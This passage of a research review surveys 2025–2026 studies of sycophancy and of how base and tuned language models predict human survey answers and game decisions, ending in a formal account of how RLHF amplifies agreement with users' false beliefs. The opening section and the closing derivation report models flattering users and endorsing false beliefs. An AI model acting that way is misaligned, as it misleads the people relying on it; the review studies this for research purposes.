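Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. However, "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. Reporting both is useful because a model can become less sycophantic simply by being harsher to everyone.

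OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with seven points on safety, covering topics such as cyberattacks, attempts to bypass safeguards and the monitoring of the model's reasoning. None of them mentions sycophancy. This suggests that sycophancy was no longer among the company's most prominent concerns, though it doesn't show that OpenAI dropped the tests it promised in 2025. The card does report progress on a related problem, emotional reliance among users under 18.

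OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic when it released the model. In ELEPHANT, GPT-5 was more direct than GPT-4o and less likely to clear both parties to a conflict of wrongdoing, but it still validated users about 45 percentage points more often than people did. It also left users' unfounded assumptions unchallenged more often than any of the other ten models, 95% of the time compared with an average of 86%.

 

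Tests can also miss the conditions in which people use a model. ELEPHANT collects one reply to one message, without the long conversations or stored memories that a regular user builds up. Researchers also usually query models through an API, a connection for software that bypasses the chat product and its system prompt. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two routes on 1,000 of ELEPHANT's Reddit posts and 1,000 of its matched pairs, and finds that social sycophancy differs between them. OpenAI relied on such a difference in April 2025, when its first remedy for GPT-4o was to rewrite the system prompt without changing the model.

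## Testing models against human survey answers, 2025 and 2026

Tests of sycophancy score a model's replies one at a time. To use a model as a stand-in for a population, researchers have to compare its whole distribution of answers with people's, as Santurkar and colleagues did in 2023 with American opinion polls. Later studies covered many more kinds of question and found that a tuned model's accuracy depends heavily on whether it answers as a respondent or directly estimates the share of people who would give each answer.

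### Scoring a predicted distribution

The usual measure of error is the total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the real ones. The sum is halved because it counts each misplaced point twice, once where the model's share is too high and once where it is too low. If people split 60-30-10 over three options and a model predicts 80-15-5, the differences are 20, 15 and 5 points, which add up to 40. The TVD is therefore 0.20, meaning that a fifth of the model's probability is on the wrong option.

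Whether 0.20 is a good result depends on the question, because even a guess that gives every option an equal share does well when people are divided. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, therefore compared the model's distance with that of a uniform guess:

S = 100 × [1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform)]

A score of 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than uniform guessing. In the example, the uniform guess is 0.27 away from the real answers, so the model scores 25. A model certain of the first option would be 0.40 away and score −50. When people split evenly, the uniform guess's distance is zero and can't be used as the denominator, so Hu and colleagues instead divide by its average distance over all questions in a dataset.

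### SimBench, October 2025

SimBench combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, ratings of jokes and choices between lotteries. In one part of the test, models predict the answers of everyone in a dataset, and in the other, those of a particular group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.90. Ten models scored below zero, meaning their predictions were worse, on average, than assuming that all options were equally popular. Larger models generally scored higher, and tuning tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

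| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |

Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it could use up to 4,000 tokens to reason.

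The leading models did best on stated opinions and worse on lotteries and moral dilemmas. They often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about Machiavellianism and conspiracy theories, and on ratings of jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models against objectionable views makes those views hard to simulate, although that does not obviously explain the poor results on jokes.

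Scores also fell when models had to predict a specific group instead of the general population. The average loss was 9.91 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.24 for groups defined by gender. The team had chosen questions on which groups differ most, so the loss on typical questions is probably smaller.

### Where people agree and where they divide

The study's central finding is that the effect of tuning depends on how divided people are. Hu and colleagues measured division by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all options are equally popular. They sorted the questions by entropy and compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. The 60-30-10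 split has an entropy of 0.82, close to the point where the gain disappears.

Part of this pattern follows from the scoring, which, like the measure in Santurkar and colleagues' study, favours evenly spread guesses on divisive questions. A uniform guess scores 100 where people split evenly and below zero where they agree. The lower scores after tuning show that tuned models put too much probability on too few answers to divisive questions, but they are weaker evidence that the base models could predict how opinion was divided.

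To explain why tuning helped overall despite these losses, Hu and colleagues used a causal mediation analysis. This method divides an effect into a part that works through some intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's prediction, and a part that does not. They fitted two regressions:

entropy = a × tuned + controls

score = c × tuned + b × entropy + controls

The variable "tuned" is 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model. The analysis controls for the entropy of the human answers, the dataset and the model family. Tuning lowered the normalised entropy of predictions by 0.11 (a), and each unit of entropy added 15.60 points (b). Reduced entropy therefore lowered the score by 1.74 points, calculated from the unrounded values. The remaining effect of tuning (c) was a gain of 6.46 points, for a total gain of 4.72.

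Hu and colleagues attribute the gain of 6.46 mainly to better instruction-following, which would help a model take on the role described in the prompt. This is an interpretation, since c includes every effect of tuning that does not pass through entropy. The analysis supports a causal claim only if the controls account for every other relevant difference between base and tuned models, and the controls omit an important one.

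### Separating the training from the way of asking

Hu and colleagues used the method that suited each kind of model. For base models, they read the probability of each option's letter as the next token. They had tuned models write what percentage of the group would choose each option. When they read token probabilities from tuned models as well, every one they tested did much worse, and many scored far below zero.

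The gap between 40.80 and 15.90 therefore reflects differences in both training and questioning, as well as differences between the models themselves. The same problem affects the 13 matched pairs and the mediation analysis, where the gain of 6.46 includes any benefit of stating percentages. OLMo-2's 13-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 13.83 as a base model, −20.54 after supervised fine-tuning and 9.42 after DPO. A change in how well it wrote down percentages is a simpler explanation than a large loss of information about people followed by its recovery from comparisons between answers, which seems unlikely.

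Grief-Albert and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing three matched pairs of models on two tasks. They used 59 questions on economic matters from a 2019 Pew survey, for Americans as a whole and for six groups. In one task, each model answered each question 100 times in free text, as if it were being interviewed, and another language model sorted the answers into the survey's options. In the other, each model directly stated the share of people who would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance, so lower is better.

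| Model | Simulated respondents, base | Simulated respondents, tuned | Stated shares, base | Stated shares, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Tuning increased the error of simulated respondents by 0.12 to 0.20 but changed the error of stated shares by less than 0.04. It therefore mainly reduces the accuracy of answers a model gives in character. For a researcher who needs only the overall shares, the best option in the table is to have a large tuned model state them.

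The base models were also inaccurate. Their average distance was about the same as that of a uniform guess, 0.271. They did somewhat better on the Wasserstein distance, which counts a neighbouring option on a scale as a smaller error. Their answers also reflected real differences between groups, but at about 70% of their true size. Tuned models made the groups about twice as different as they really are, which suggests caricature.

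### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether a tuned model that states reasonable shares for each answer also produces those shares when it answers many times. They mainly used GPT-4o, by then an old model. The simplest test required no knowledge of public opinion. They gave the model a target distribution, asked for one draw from it, and repeated the request 200 times. Each call was independent, so any variety had to come from the model's own probabilities.

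GPT-4o returned the same number in 94.3% of calls when the numbers 1 to 5 were supposed to be equally likely. On five uneven target distributions, one option made up at least 98% of answers. When told to answer 1 half of the time and 5 the other half, the model answered 1 every time, so it apparently followed only the part of the instruction that ruled out 2, 3 and 4.

Raising the temperature could not fix this. On some targets, the most likely option was over a million times as probable as the second (a difference of more than 14 in log probability). Turning such odds into a 70-30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allowed a maximum of 2.

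GPT-4o came within 0.03 of the target distribution on average when asked to write it out as probabilities or as a list of examples. When it was asked for single draws, in eight different ways, its average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52. This contrast shows that the model could restate the distribution but could not sample from it. The contrast is poor evidence of deeper knowledge, because the prompt had supplied the distribution.

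A second test used 100 questions from Pew surveys, and the model had to supply the knowledge itself. In the usual method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 invented people, and the distance between its pooled answers and the real ones was 0.46. Asking the model once for the share of people giving each answer, without inventing any people, cut the distance to 0.22. Using descriptions of real survey respondents did not make the simulated answers more accurate. Even on the 25 questions where the model's stated shares were least accurate, they were closer to the real answers than the pooled answers were (0.339 versus 0.494).

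Jang and colleagues also repeated some questions 50 times with the same invented person, and in 57% of cases the answer never changed. Each description listed only six attributes, such as age, party and income, and real people who share all six often disagree. A model that gives them all one answer misses this disagreement, though the same consistency would be reasonable for a real individual, who has settled opinions on many subjects.

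Comparisons with base models suggest that tuning is a major cause. In three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average distance from stated targets was 0.19 or 0.20 before tuning and between 0.34 and 0.54 afterwards. One family, Mistral, had supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so preference-based fine-tuning is not the only cause. In OLMo-2, the distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Further training on ordinary text and code caused no such increase in a Qwen model. Even before tuning, all three models failed on both of the uneven five-option targets.

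Some researchers need separate answers because they want to simulate a conversation or follow each invented person through several questions. For these uses, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description between calls. This reduced the distance on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36, still well above the 0.22 from a direct request.

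*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study that predicted survey results in advance, also found that simulated answers varied less than human ones. Across 22 questions, the average variance was 0.06 for the simulated answers and 0.10 for the human ones. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 between predicted and real ranks, but the correlation for variances was only 0.31. A statistical test found a difference between the simulated and human distributions on all but two questions.

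### The newest models, measured in respondents

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were well behind the leading models by late 2026. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. They took most of their older questions from SimBench but used a different scale, so the results cannot extend its ranking. The scale expresses a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average:

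r = V / G

G is the model's squared error, summed over each question's options and averaged across questions. V is the average of Σ H(i)[1 − H(i)], where H(i) is the share of people who chose option i. V is also the squared error to expect from asking one person. For the 60-30-10 split, V is 0.54. The prediction of 80-15-5 has a squared error of 0.065, so a model that did equally well on every such question would be about as accurate as a survey of 8 respondents. A uniform guess would be about as accurate as a survey of 4.

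On 961 older questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23 respondents, GPT-6 Astra 21 and a uniform guess 4.4. Some of these results may reflect memorised surveys, since Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, a well-known American study, but between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programmes. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training. Both models did better on these, with Claude Fable 5.2 worth 49 respondents and GPT-6 Astra 35, probably because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better.

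These models estimate the public's answers much better than a uniform guess but much worse than an ordinary poll. A sample of 49 people has a typical error of 7 percentage points on a question that splits the public 60 to 40. The models' errors were also uneven, with a tenth of the older questions producing half of Claude Fable 5.2's total squared error.

Combining models hardly helped, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On the older questions, all sixteen together were as informative as 25 respondents. When Claude Fable 5.2's estimate of a share was off by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between two leading models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Smaller open models can differ widely on less familiar subjects. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues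 (2026) asked nine of them for preferences among airports, restaurants and products, and found that the choice of model affected the stated shares more than the wording of the prompt did.

Bang and colleagues also had some models answer as a panel of sixteen invented individuals. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 22.0 respondents when they averaged the panel's answers, compared with 23.2 when it stated the shares. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 16.0 and 20.3. These differences are much smaller than the one Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, so the gap between describing and answering may have narrowed in newer models. However, the comparison uses the panel's average, so it does not show whether one invented person would give varied answers in repeated calls.

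### What a match with the overall shares leaves open

Companies that offer simulated survey panels often validate them by comparing the panel's total for each answer with a published survey. Even a panel that matches every total can be wrong about who holds which combination of views. For example, if half of a population supports higher taxes and half supports more public spending, the two halves could be the same people or not overlap at all, and the totals would be the same.

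Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested the usual way of validating synthetic survey panels. Several models answered three American and German surveys as up to 500 invented people, each described by four demographic attributes. The questions let respondents select more than one option. As a control, the same models estimated what percentage of the population would select each option, without playing a respondent.

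Across nine pairings of a model with a survey, the panels' totals were off by an average of 12.39 percentage points and the direct estimates by 6.27. The direct estimates were more accurate in all nine. Since a method with no simulated people can pass the test, passing it does not prove that a panel simulates people. The panels also left out common experiences. With two of the five models, none of the simulated Americans had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had.

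Part of the panels' error came from asking for definite choices. When each invented person instead gave a probability for every option, the average error fell to 5.34 points, after an adjustment for a survey that limited the number of choices. This was slightly lower than the average error of the direct estimates, though the panels did better in only four of the nine pairings. Asking for probabilities changes what the panel measures, because a real respondent either ticks a box or leaves it empty.

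Small groups were harder to predict. Doudkin calculated unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups in the American survey. Using the national figures for every group gave an average error of 7.00 points, compared with 7.47 for the direct estimates and 7.65 for the better of the two panel methods. The models' adjustments for each group thus made their predictions slightly worse than no adjustment. Three groups is a small sample, but an exploratory analysis of thirty more, with two models, had the same result. The models often judged correctly which groups would choose an option more, but misjudged how popular it was overall. Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in simulated panels, which these results make harder to validate.

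The newest models did better on broader groups. In Bang and colleagues' tests on weekly American polls, using the national result as the estimate for each group was as accurate as surveying 15 people from that group. Claude Fable 5.2's prediction was as accurate as surveying 27, while the weakest of the eleven GPT and Claude models matched a survey of only 6. When the prompt included the national result, Claude Fable 5.2's figure rose to 163, and all eleven models beat the national result alone. A model can therefore help estimate how a group differs from everyone else once real people have supplied the overall figure.

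Predicting individual answers is harder than reproducing overall distributions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested models on an American attitude survey and a survey of values in 63 countries. The models reproduced overall distributions reasonably well, but their apparent skill at predicting individual answers disappeared when they were compared with simple methods that predict a person's answer from demographic data without a language model.

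## Predicting what people do in games, 2026

In a game with several rounds, unlike in a survey, people respond to how the other player has treated them. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Eilam Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well base and tuned models predict people's decisions in such games. The base models did much better, but the tuned models were better at predicting decisions that people made only once.

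### How people should bargain and how they do

A normative theory describes how people should choose, and a descriptive theory describes how they do choose. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 dollars to divide, and in the last round Alice offers Bob 20. If Bob refuses, both get nothing, so he should accept if he cares only about money. But many people refuse such offers, especially after a series of stingy ones, because they would rather punish the other player than take the money. A model that always predicts acceptance gives the normative answer but is often wrong about what people do.

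The word "should" can refer to rational self-interest or to social approval, and the two can conflict. The usual standard in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a common version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although most people would approve of cooperation.

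Eilam Shapira and colleagues use "normative" in two senses. They expect tuned models to predict cooperative, fair and socially appropriate conduct because raters reward such answers, but their numerical test measures how close the predictions are to equilibrium.

### Reading predictions from 120 pairs of models

The study used 120 pairs of models with publicly available parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a tuned model from the same developer, and the models ranged from about 0.1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They predicted 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game:

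- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each round. The human accepts or rejects each offer.
- In persuasion, a seller describes a product in each of 20 rounds and the human decides whether to buy it. The seller profits from every sale, so the buyer has to judge from experience whether to trust the descriptions.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The human can accept, reject, or leave to trade with a third party for no gain.
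- In the repeated matrix games, 195 people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones.

For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of the game, followed by an unfinished line of code in which the next word had to be the decision. They then read the probabilities of the possible words and rescaled them to add up to one. In bargaining this gives

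P(accept) = π(accept|x) / [π(accept|x) + π(reject|x)]

If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.3, its predicted probability of acceptance is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. The model writes no text, so its style and the sampling temperature have no effect.

The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and what people did, with acceptance counted as 1 and refusal as 0. It is positive if the model gives higher probabilities of acceptance to the offers people accepted than to the ones they refused. The correlation does not measure whether the probabilities are at the right level, so a high score does not guarantee distributional faithfulness. For example, if 55%, 60% and 65% of people accept three offers and a model predicts 10%, 50% and 90%, the correlation across the three is 1.

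For each kind of game, the researchers excluded a pair of models if either one gave the decision words less than 80% of its probability on average, because rescaling a small share of the probability is unreliable. They also excluded pairs in which both models had correlations below 0.3, since comparing two poor predictors is uninformative. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons.

### The lead of the base models

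The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of the 235 comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1.

| Game | Human decisions | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

In this main test, the base models received plain text and the tuned models received the chat format they had been trained on. This difference in format does not explain the result, because the base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received identical plain prompts and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format. The filters do not explain it either, because the base models led by 380 to 100 without them.

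Rewording the instructions hardly helped the tuned models. Across ten versions of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won by 105 to 3 when the instruction was to predict what a participant had decided, and by 100 to 6 when it was to maximise personal gain. The second instruction should have narrowed the gap if the tuned models had only been expressing an assistant's politeness.

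The base models' advantage also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. It rose from 0.35 to 0.43 in negotiation and from 0.04 to 0.11 in the matrix games. In persuasion, the base models' lead was larger when the seller knew the product's quality (29 to 2) than when the seller did not (32 to 14). Eilam Shapira and colleagues suggest that base models better capture how people use strategic information.

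### Where the tuned models win

The base models' advantage disappeared when there was no history. In the first round, tuned models won by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, the base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Of the tuned models' first-round leads, only the one in bargaining was statistically significant, so the safer conclusion for the other two games is that the base models had no advantage at the start.

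To test single decisions more thoroughly, the researchers used 2,416 one-shot games, in which two players each choose once between two options. The data contained about 93,000 human decisions, and the models now predicted the share of people who chose each option. Tuned models won 57 to 14 overall and led in all 12 types of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The researchers also calculated the equilibrium of each one-shot game, which in some games is a probability. Suppose that players in the Battle of the Sexes get 2 points for meeting at their own favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other's favourite and 0 for missing each other. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time, which leaves the other indifferent between the two places. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium predictions. The models' predictions had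 an average correlation with the equilibrium predictions of 0.41 for the tuned models and 0.28 for the base models.

The last test had no opponent. In each of 1,001 problems, about 30 people chose between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of 10 dollars (otherwise 2) and an 80% chance of 7 dollars (otherwise 1). The tuned model better predicted the share of people choosing each lottery in 62 of 90 model pairs.

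### What could cause the reversal

The tuned models' success on one-shot games and lotteries is evidence against a general loss of ability, which should have made them worse at every task. Eilam Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning changes which patterns of behaviour a model expresses, but not its underlying knowledge. They connect this to the exact solution of the penalised objective, which favours answers with high rewards. If raters dislike bluffing and retaliation, a tuned model will underestimate how often people do either, and people have more chances to do both in repeated games.

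Greater confidence alone is an unlikely explanation. Making all the predictions more extreme would keep them in the same order, so it would rarely turn a clearly positive correlation into a negative one. In bargaining, the correlation for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 0.39 before tuning to −0.27 afterwards. On average, the tuned model gave a higher probability of acceptance to offers that people refused than to offers they accepted.

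However, tuned models may have become worse only at using a long record of play. Such a model would also do well on one-shot games and badly on repeated ones. Kang and colleagues found that a short sample of someone's conversation is enough to make a base model continue in that person's manner, and they argue that tuning removes much of this flexibility. The history of a game is a similar sample, because it shows whether a player is patient, trusting or vindictive, so a tuned model would make less use of it. The first round has no history, and a tuned model's skill at following instructions may matter more there.

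Closeness to equilibrium does not distinguish between these explanations, because a model that is better at interpreting payoff tables will come closer to equilibrium, and therefore also to people where people play near equilibrium. A better test would use games in which people depart from equilibrium and check whether tuned models err towards it.

Some evidence also goes against the idea that tuning teaches models to expect cooperation. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied the moves models make themselves, not their predictions of people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, three large tuned models cooperated in every round when asked only for a move, while the tuned Llama-3-8B nearly always defected. The cooperation disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". *Same Method, Different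 Task* (2026), a paper on social simulation with language models, cites Lekeas and Stamatopoulos as finding that the internal tendency to cooperate was stronger in the base version of Llama-3-8B than in the tuned one.

Tuning therefore seems to have moved this model away from approved behaviour and towards equilibrium play. It also made the model worse at predicting people's moves in the repeated matrix games, where the correlation fell from 0.42 to −0.21. This is only one pair of models, but an added bias towards cooperation cannot easily explain the drop there.

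### How far the result can be trusted

The headline ratio counts narrow and large wins equally. In the matrix games, base models won 81 of 94 comparisons, but the median difference for the largest models was only 0.11. Even the better predictors were far from accurate. The highest correlation for any model in bargaining was 0.45, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation in people's decisions.

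The reported probability that chance produced the overall result is below 10⁻⁴⁰. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but models from the same family share much of their training. Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons, and three tuned Code Llama models each appear in two pairs. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, though base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

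The evidence for the reversal is less reliable. The appendix lists the correlation between each model's predictions and human choices in the one-shot games, and all the values are between -0.16 and 0.16. No pair listed would pass the filter of 0.3, yet the paper reports that 71 pairs did. Either the list or the description of the analysis must be wrong, so the result of 57 to 14 needs checking.

The lottery figures are consistent with the reported result, but the tuned models did not lead everywhere. Among the ten Qwen pairs with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model did better in seven and the tuned model in two, with one tie. Some other base models did surprisingly badly. For example, the correlation for Yi-1.5-34B was 0.13 before tuning and 0.74 afterwards, while a Qwen base model of similar size reached 0.80. This suggests that the Yi base model could not handle the task as presented,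 and that tuning fixed this.

The human players all faced language models. Few can have been sure of this, because the opponent in the first three games had a name such as Alice, and participants in the matrix games knew that it might be artificial. But the model's moves and messages made up half of the history each person reacted to, and two people might provoke or forgive each other in ways that never occurred in these games.

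The study also compared models only at the start and end of tuning, so its results cannot show that training on human preferences caused the loss. In bargaining, the correlation for the study's 7-billion-parameter Mistral models fell from 0.43 before tuning to below 0.10 afterwards. Jang and colleagues describe a Mistral model of about that size as having had supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. If that description applies to the versions in this study, a large loss can occur without preference-based fine-tuning.

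Other comparisons of training stages also found effects from supervised fine-tuning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that the instruction-following and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 already differed in their choices between risky options after supervised fine-tuning, and that DPO and reinforcement learning caused no systematic change. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that the stage with the largest effect on story writing depends on the model. A measure of how many continuations remain likely fell by 42.3% during supervised fine-tuning and 20.5% during DPO in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, but by 14.9% and 25.6% in the 13-billion-parameter version. Neither study tested predictions of human behaviour.

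### A larger test with no reversal

The closest independent test, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026), assembled transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. It measured the probability that each model gave to every response a person made. Unlike a correlation, this measure penalises a model that ranks the options correctly but is too confident.

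Base models fitted people's responses better than tuned models in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The difference grew over successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even though newer base models predicted people better than older ones. Tuned models were also less likely to give their top ranking to the option a person had chosen, so overconfidence was not the only problem.

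Binz and colleagues found the loss in every area of psychology they examined, including economic games and risky choices. Their data include the one-shot games and repeated matrix games that Eilam Shapira and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent. But their results conflict on lotteries, where tuned models did better in the earlier study.

A difference in the prompts is one possible explanation. Binz and colleagues gave the models a transcript of the participant's session up to each response, so even when the problems were separate, the prompt usually included that person's earlier answers. Eilam Shapira's team presented each lottery without earlier answers. Base models may therefore need examples of a person's behaviour more than they need a game with an opponent. Neither team tested this directly, for example by adding and removing the earlier choices while keeping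 the problem the same.

Adding information about a participant's age, nationality, education and similar traits changed the fit by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, so it could not replace such examples.

Further training does not always cause this loss. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on the choices of participants in psychological experiments, predicted people's behavior better than its starting model, even on tasks it was not trained on. The average improvement was 0.28 standard deviations, more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning.

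### Games and surveys compared

Large tuned models made the most accurate predictions in surveys, and much of the apparent conflict with the game results comes from a difference in method. In surveys, tuned models did well when they stated what share of people would give each answer, but badly when Hu and colleagues read their token probabilities. Both game studies also used token probabilities. Nobody in these studies asked a tuned model to write that a player had, say, a 30% chance of accepting.

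The studies also score models differently. A survey score usually measures how far predicted shares are from real ones, while the correlation in the game study measures whether a model can tell likely acceptances from unlikely ones. The mix of questions matters too, since in the tests by Hu and colleagues, tuning helped most on questions where people agree.

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent tuned models can predict a player's next move by stating it, given the rules of the game and that player's earlier moves. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5 was off by 17.7 on average, the smallest error among 20 models, while Centaur was off by 23.3. Eilam Shapira's team recommends base models for predicting behaviour over several rounds, but their largest model had 72 billion parameters. Developers of leading closed models do not release base versions, so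 for a single best guess, a much stronger tuned model may still be the better choice.

The predictions of leading general-purpose models vary too little to represent a realistic population. Across nine tasks that included games and personality questionnaires, they varied only 53% to 70% as much as people's answers, compared with 93% for Centaur. This is partly a result of the task. A model that minimizes average error should predict a typical move whenever it is unsure, which makes its predictions less varied than people's actual moves.

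## How a bias in ratings becomes more agreement, 2026

Eilam Shapira's team traced the errors of tuned models in repeated games to the exact solution of the penalised objective. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (ICML 2026), Itai Shapira and colleagues used the same solution to work out when tuning increases sycophancy, meaning that the tuned model agrees with users' false beliefs more often than its reference model does. They also derived the smallest change to the reward that would prevent the increase.

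### A slight preference with a large effect

Suppose a user states a false belief and the reference model agrees with it 30% of the time. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer's reward is then about 0.5 higher. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another.

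Under the exact solution, the odds of agreement, meaning its probability divided by that of correction, therefore grow by a factor of exp(0.5/β). With β = 0.25 the factor is e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.43 to 3.17, and the tuned model agrees 76% of the time. (In the paper, β stands for the inverse of this weight, so a large β there means strong optimisation.)

The table gives the result for other values of β, and for a reference model that almost never agrees.

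| β | Agreement after tuning, from 30% | Agreement after tuning, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 1% |
| 1 | 41% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |

At β = 0.1 the model agrees 98% of the time, although raters chose the correction in 38% of comparisons. Itai Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when the reference model gives the correct answer a high probability. The last column shows that this holds only when optimisation is moderate.

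### The covariance result

Real answers of the same kind differ in reward, so the paper states the condition more generally. A is 1 if an answer endorses the false belief in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The user may only imply the belief, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change.

The average of A over a model's answers is the share that agree. Under the exact solution, this share is the reference model's average of A exp(r/β), divided by Z, its average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the original share gives

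change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over answers from the reference model. It is positive if agreeing answers have larger weights exp(r/β), on average, than correcting ones. With p for the original share, and m₁ and m₀ for the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the formula becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement with a given prompt therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The derivation doesn't depend on what A measures, so the same condition applies to any other trait of an answer, such as a confident tone.

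When optimisation is weak, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change is then approximately

p(1 − p)Δ / β

where Δ is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. In the example with β = 10, this gives 0.21 × 0.5/10, or about one percentage point, as in the table. For a large enough β, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

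### Rare answers with very high scores

Under strong optimisation, the average reward no longer determines whether agreement rises or falls, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest rewards. The paper proves this with a simple construction, and a variant of it shows the size of the effect. In the variant, every agreeing answer has a reward of 0.5. Of the correcting answers, 99% have a reward of 0, and the other 1%, which are exceptionally clear and tactful, have a reward of 3. The average reward for corrections is only 0.03, so weak optimisation should increase agreement.

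| β | Agreement after tuning, from 30% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% |

Agreement rises at first, but at β = 0.25 each exceptional correction has a weight of e¹², about 160,000, compared with 7.4 for an agreeing answer, so these few corrections dominate. The reverse can also happen when corrections score higher on average but a few agreeing answers get very high rewards because of a weakness in the reward model. Those answers then dominate as β falls. A developer who checks only average rewards would miss this.

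Itai Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-N selection:

change in agreement = N Cov(A, U^(N−1))

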